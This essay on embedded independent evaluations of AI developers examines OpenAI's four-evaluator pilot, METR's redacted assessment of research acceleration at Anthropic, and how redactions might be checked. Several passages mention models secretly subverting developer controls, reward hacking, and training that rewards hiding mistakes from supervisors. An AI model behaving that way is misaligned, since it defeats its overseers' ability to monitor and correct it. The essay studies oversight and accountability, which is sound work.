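OpenAI announced its pilot on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines what the evaluators published with the parts of the announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessments deal with subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's controls, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

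| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages subversion, whether it occurs in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that its monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
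| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What a model's internals show while it is training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under METR's terms, scope has at least two layers. OpenAI selected the reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the scores it gets, and METR decides what to search for and which experiments to do within that run. This gives METR real independence, but METR can't use it to learn whether something went wrong in a run that OpenAI didn't select.

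Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of how such a contract divides the decisions. Transluce can test a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and can review selected tests and a large number of transcripts. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member involved, and may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is nominally independent but still part of the organisation under study.

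Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to employee-like access. It plans to report every request that OpenAI turned down and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

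The approved list is the hardest restriction to defend. An employee who thinks a safety test is badly flawed may be the most useful person at the company to an evaluator, but she is unlikely to come forward if her employer has to hear about it first. Some other limits, such as starting with a few models, are easier to accept in a pilot.

### Apollo's complaint

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two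 sides were still talking.

OpenAI's announcement had promised Apollo access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. The plural nouns support Apollo's position, since one part of one model's training does not easily fit the word "models". But "selected" let OpenAI choose what to share, and the promise covered only the first of two stages. Under Article 40, a researcher could have taken this disagreement to the regulator, who would have decided it by a fixed date.

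The narrower scope would greatly limit what Apollo can conclude. One of the claims it set out to test is that training did not encourage subversion. Suppose one of a model's 20 training stages rewards it for hiding things from its supervisors. An evaluator who examines one stage at random has a 5 per cent chance of picking that stage, and an evaluator who examines five at random has a 25 per cent chance. If the developer picks the stage, the evaluator can't calculate the odds, and a clean result would be evidence about that stage but almost none about the model as a whole.

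Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access is too limited to assess the claims in Apollo's remit. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said before the dispute the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Apollo seems to have signed anyway partly because it had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential. This gives the evaluator some leverage, since a company that wants credit for openness won't want the public to know what it refused to show. But each use of the right reduces the company's goodwill, and the company can decline to invite the evaluator back.

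### Why developers limit access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) discusses three of the serious reasons developers have for caution, each of which justifies a different kind of limit on access.

The first is the loss of trade secrets. An embedded evaluator may overhear a conversation or notice a project unrelated to her work, and supervision can't make her forget it. A temporary ban on joining a competitor afterwards helps more. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, may not take paid work for a year from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, with a strong enough ban, an evaluator might pose less risk in this respect than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

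Security is a weaker reason to keep evaluators out of the building, though developers often cite it too. An evaluator who works on site, on a machine the company controls, has no remote login for a thief to steal, so the case for embedding evaluators gets stronger as the material gets more sensitive.

The second reason is that when an evaluator writes down a company's failings, a court may demand the document. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report written by its security consultant. A developer that invites evaluators takes on a legal risk that a rival can avoid by refusing them. This is a good argument for giving evaluators' notes some protection, and an even better one for making evaluation compulsory, so that careful companies are not the only ones exposed.

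The third is staff time. Someone has to explain the systems to the evaluators, supervise them and answer their questions, often while a release is approaching. The evaluators are short of staff too, since few organisations can do this work.

Of the three, staff time justifies the narrowest scope, at least at first. Secrecy mostly justifies rules about what evaluators can take out of the building. If the same person checks her notes at the door, an evaluator who reads records from ten training runs in a locked room can take away no more than one who reads records from a single run, although she may remember more. Sampling would reduce both the demand on staff time and the risk to secrecy. Charnock and colleagues point out that training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, are sensitive mainly in bulk, so a developer could let an evaluator see a small random sample that the developer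 hadn't chosen.

They would also have the developer grant an evaluator's additional requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell her. Under Transluce's contract, OpenAI decides on such requests at its discretion.

### The missing lever

A drug company can't decide alone what the people who assess its products may see. In the United States, it may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to submit its trial results, and the agency's own statisticians can reanalyse the data on individual patients. The FDA can also inspect factories and trial sites, ask for another study, or refuse approval, so a company that withholds evidence risks being unable to sell the drug.

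When an AI evaluator can't get the evidence it needs, the developer loses very little. If Apollo reports that it could not tell whether training encouraged subversion, OpenAI may get some bad publicity, but it can still release the model. The Fable 5 order showed that the US government can stop a product, but the government acted after the release, and not because an evaluator had lacked access.

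Requiring approval has drawbacks that would matter a lot to AI developers. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, and a leading model can be outdated by then. According to Faisal, OpenAI also argues that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. A lighter rule could make a developer delay release until its evaluator confirms that she saw what she needed, without any official judging whether the model is safe. Even under this rule, someone would have to stop evaluators from making unreasonable demands.

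The EU has come closest to creating a way to compel access. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025, offers a way to show compliance. Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched and found nobody suitable. The developer appoints the evaluator and, because the code doesn't define "appropriate" access, also makes the first judgement about how much access to give.

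The Act itself contains the stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from these developers, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As under Article 40, a public body can insist on access and choose who gets it. But the Commission has to decide to act in each case, and an evaluator can't start the process by filing an application after a developer turns them away.

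American rules leave more to the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which developers signed with President Trump in September, is a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presents its four-evaluator pilot as a way to meet them, and he thinks the pilot falls well short of Altman's earlier promise. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may well write the first contracts without them.

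The Accord doesn't make audits compulsory, but an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. The developer still hires the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, so it may leave out the question an independent researcher most wants to ask.

### Who pays and who chooses

Even a compulsory audit can fail if the company picks a friendly auditor. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to have their pollution audited but chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some plants were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements.

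Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants responded by polluting less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the fund. Repeated measurements may explain much of it, and they are easier to make on a chimney than on a model whose developer controls access.

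Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections for AI. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving from an auditor to a developer or vice versa. They also call for new ways to pay auditors and for an official body to oversee them, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

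Disclosure is a sensible start because evaluators may already have business ties to the developers they assess. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may speak well of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Large consulting firms can offer more staff, but they also have more business to lose. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's employees to use Claude. If Accenture evaluated Anthropic's safety practices, it would be judging a company whose products its consultants help to sell.

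A shared fund could weaken some of these ties. Each developer would pay a fee, perhaps in proportion to the computing power it uses for training, and an independent body would assign the evaluators and set the minimum scope. Drug companies similarly pay the FDA more than $4 million to review a typical new application and have no say in who reviews it. But critics suspect that these fees make the agency too eager to please the industry, so a fund wouldn't remove the problem entirely.

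Money may be the smaller part of an evaluator's dependence on a developer. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond free computing power and the use of OpenAI's equipment and offices, yet OpenAI still decides what Transluce sees. A non-profit evaluator also needs the developer to invite it back, and a fund that only covered its costs would leave that decision with the developer. Selecting evaluators independently of the developer would help more, even with only a handful of qualified organisations, because a harsh report would not reduce an evaluator's chance of getting the next assignment.

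Developers would probably insist on some control over who enters their offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, has a workable compromise. The agency proposes inspectors, but each one needs the country's consent, partly to protect its industrial secrets. An AI developer could likewise reject a person on security grounds without choosing which organisation sends the replacement or what the replacement may ask.

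## What may be published and who redacts it

Inspectors eventually have to tell the public what they found, whoever sends them, and the company that let them in may want to remove some of it first. Drug companies also want to remove information before it is published, and in Europe a public agency decides how much they can remove.

### How Europe publishes drug trials

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU usually has to send the European Medicines Agency (EMA) full reports of its clinical trials. These can run to thousands of pages and cover how the company designed each trial, who took part and what happened to them. In 2016 EMA began publishing these reports online after the decision on each medicine.

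The company first marks the passages it wants to black out, either because they could identify patients or because they may contain confidential commercial information. EMA defines the latter as information that isn't already public and whose release may undermine the company's legitimate economic interests. The company has to justify each of these redactions, and EMA accepts or rejects them one by one. A company that disagrees can go to the EU's courts. In the first year, commercial redactions affected well under 1 per cent of the pages.

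The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, backed the agency in January 2020 in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*. An outsider had asked EMA for a trial report from PTC, which made a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. EMA removed details such as batch numbers and laboratory methods and proposed to release the rest. PTC argued that the whole report was confidential. One of the court's advisers had favoured a general presumption of secrecy for such reports, but the judges held that EMA didn't have to apply one. A company must show how releasing a particular passage would harm it, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not purely hypothetical. The case arose under the EU's general law on access to documents, but a company that objects to routine publication has to make much the same argument.

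Whatever EMA blacks out, its own staff have read. The public loses a detail, while the body that judges the drug loses nothing.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay METR.

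METR received a lot of data. Its own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations.

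METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

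The public part of the evidence is mostly a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. After October 2025, AECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A year of work brings about 13 months' worth of the earlier progress at 1.1 and nearly three years' worth at 2.9. Adding other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores had understated its progress.

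METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people now tried many ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat that as very loose evidence, because a person who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

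### The evidence METR couldn't show

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

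METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table sorts the main items by question, drawing on Bot Mutiny and Brinsa.

| Question | What METR could publish | What it saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The AECI trend, including unreleased models | Key intermediate measures, and estimates of algorithmic progress (better results from the same computing power) |
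| What is causing it? | The 80 per cent estimate, some staff members' views | Some of the evidence for weighing AI against other causes |
| Could anything slow it down? | The finding that no clear bottleneck stood in the way | Details of possible bottlenecks |
| What comes next? | Researchers' reports of early "signs of life" in autonomous AI research | Details of forecasts |

A reader who trusts only the published evidence can conclude that the acceleration was somewhere between barely noticeable and nearly threefold. To conclude that it was "about twice, and mostly because of AI", the reader has to rely on METR. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be true, but an outsider can't confirm it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even if METR is honest, another competent team might have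 read the evidence differently.

METR also disclosed other reasons for caution. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Readers of a redacted report need these disclosures because they have little else to help them judge the people who saw the evidence.

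### Two versions of a risk report

On the same day, METR published a companion piece that shows how much readers of a public report can miss. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models and shared a private version with METR. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa recounts, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

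METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

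The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, so only a reader with both versions could have caught the problem. EMA has both versions whenever it reviews a company's redactions. Commercial secrecy is not a convincing reason for the vaguer wording either. A rival learns almost nothing about how to train a model from hearing that Anthropic's speed-up is close to two, and in November Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of about two.

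Earlier reviews didn't always include this comparison. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received the unredacted text and described the redactions (METR, 2026). But when it reviewed the company's February report on automated research, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence and said it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. In the same review, METR found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion. So METR has been able to publish an unfavorable verdict, but publication of the evidence behind it is restricted.

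### Parliament asks for the rest

The British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee tried to get the missing evidence. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identifies the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap in UK regulation. On November 27 the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic asking for the complete METR report by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

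Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that omitting it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The letter gave one reason for all the redactions together.

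Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that a committee could still receive it in confidence, and asked for the report on those terms by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's reason is fair grounds for not publishing the report, but much weaker grounds for withholding it from the committee. MPs don't train AI models, so the information could accelerate a rival only if it got out. That is a realistic concern, since in 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. Anthropic and the committee could agree on terms that reduce the risk, such as letting named members and advisers read the report in a locked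 room without taking copies.

If Anthropic refuses again, the committee has limited options. Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents, but Parliament has few practical ways to punish a refusal, particularly by a foreign company. The US Congress has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if that was the only way to get the report.

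The best argument for Anthropic's terms is that no law required the company to show METR its forecasts or training measurements, and it might have shown much less without a right to redact. EMA, like the FDA, doesn't have to grant companies that right in exchange for access.

### What OpenAI's evaluators may publish

Each evaluator has to negotiate its own terms. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for how embedded evaluators should report their findings. The following month, the company began giving a METR team access close to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto that team's conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is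 commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

Apollo Research describes its terms at OpenAI in more detail in a summary that Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and another on tests, internal use and detection. Each will also cover the questions that Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

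| | EMA | METR's November report | Apollo's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | EMA, subject to the courts | Anthropic | OpenAI may request redactions, with no named arbiter in Apollo's summary |
| Grounds | Foreseeable commercial harm from the passage, or patients' privacy | Any non-public information | Confidentiality, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| What readers learn | Where the blacked-out passages are | That redactions exist, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions |
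| Who else sees the full evidence | The agency that judges the drug | Nobody with public authority, by right | Nobody with public authority, by right |

The bar on redacting unfavourable findings is better than an unlimited right to redact, but OpenAI could easily get around it. It is hard to prove a bad motive when nearly every damaging detail is also a trade secret. Suppose Apollo finds that a certain kind of training task rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. OpenAI can't object that this looks bad, but it can object that the design of the task is confidential, which is probably true. Apollo could then report that training had encouraged concealment but not how, and outside researchers couldn't tell whether the problem was widespread or limited to one task.

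Apollo's terms for conversations with staff are stricter. It can't publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is accurate or Apollo establishes the finding independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was down for two weeks, Apollo needs either OpenAI's attestation or a log that shows the gap. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

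There are good reasons for this rule. Employees misremember things, and an evaluator who prints a casual remark as fact can be badly wrong. A written attestation also makes it harder for the company to blame a misunderstanding if the statement turns out to be false. In a 2025 pilot, METR similarly asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions on which the review depended. METR couldn't publish the answers at the time, so readers gained little from them. Apollo's version is better because readers at least learn about a refusal. But some failures leave no record, and the company decides whether the public hears the details of those.

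### When the evidence is also the recipe

Tougher contracts would help, but they wouldn't remove the difficulty of separating evidence from trade secrets, which EMA rarely faces. Suppose 60 of 500 patients die after taking a drug, compared with 90 of 500 who took a placebo. Anyone can work out that the drug group had a third fewer deaths, and a statistician can check whether chance might explain the gap. Neither needs to know how to make the drug. The company describes its manufacturing process in a different part of the application, which EMA doesn't publish with the trial reports. Patents and other legal protections also stop competitors from simply copying the drug for some years.

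Part of METR's evidence resembles a trial result. The AECI trend shows how good Anthropic's models were over time without revealing how the company built them, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish the trend.

Evidence about causes is different because it can help competitors. To show that better training methods explain the acceleration, METR might have to show how much each method contributed, and a rival would then know which ones to copy. A competitor can also save months by learning that an approach didn't work. Even a statement about bottlenecks can help, since a rival that learns Anthropic isn't running short of training material may decide to spend its money on something else. Patents offer little protection because companies train their models in private, so it would be hard to detect that one had used another's method.

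Redaction therefore does the most harm on the questions policymakers most need answered, which are whether AI is causing the acceleration and whether the acceleration will continue. The best evidence on both is closely tied to the details of how the models are built.

Secrecy also affects the public differently in AI than in medicine. Patients usually benefit when a second drug company learns enough to make a similar medicine sooner, but a second AI developer that learns how to speed up its research may intensify a race that Anthropic's chief executive says the industry should slow. The same redaction can therefore protect the company's lead and perhaps everyone's safety. Anthropic doesn't have to choose between these reasons, and readers can't tell which carried more weight.

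Safety can also be a reason to disclose evidence. If hidden evidence would persuade governments to limit the pace of AI research, withholding it could help prolong the race. The size of this effect depends on what governments would do with the evidence and whether they could see it without rivals seeing it too.

### Ways to check a redacted report

The easiest remedy is to disclose every important redaction, as METR did. This keeps readers from assuming that evidence left out of the report doesn't exist, and lets others ask for specific material. Byrne could demand the missing material because METR had said it existed. But readers can't verify a conclusion from a list of missing evidence, so they still have to take it on trust, though they have a better idea of how much trust that requires. METR also found that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted content.

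A neutral redactor could decide what to withhold instead of the company, as EMA does. The developer would have to explain what harm publishing each passage would cause, and a single claim that the whole report would accelerate competitors would fail the test in *PTC Therapeutics*. Some of METR's evidence would probably remain secret, because Anthropic could show a foreseeable harm from releasing the details of its training methods. It would be much harder to justify withholding a figure such as the 1.97.

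The redactor would need to know what rival developers already know, and most people with that knowledge work for those developers. Redaction also takes staff. EMA suspended most of its publication of trial reports in late 2018, when it was preparing to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it only in 2023. An evaluator's report is far shorter than a drug company's file, so a small office might be able to redact it within a few weeks. The office's work would give the public good reason to think each redaction was necessary, but they would still have to trust the evaluator about whatever remained hidden.

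Sharing the full evidence in confidence with a regulator or legislature would let someone other than the evaluator verify the findings now. With only the unredacted report, Byrne's committee could check whether METR's reasoning follows from its evidence, but not whether Anthropic's figures were right. Technical staff would need the underlying data and some way to test the figures against other records. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, would be better placed to do this than a committee of MPs. The public would still be relying on trust, but if the law gave the second reader a right to the data, they could trust one that answers to the government and doesn't depend on the company for its next assignment.

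Delayed release is the only one of these remedies that would eventually let anyone check the findings. Training secrets lose value as competitors discover the same methods, so a developer might agree to publish the withheld evidence after, say, 18 months. Outsiders could then see whether METR had judged the evidence well and decide how much to trust its next report. But if the report is right that progress has doubled in pace, those 18 months would bring about three years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and any decision about the models in the report would be long past.

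A developer that promises to release a report later could also quietly edit it first. The evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete report on the first day, as FlashProve's provider does for a model's weights. Readers can then check whether the released report has been changed.
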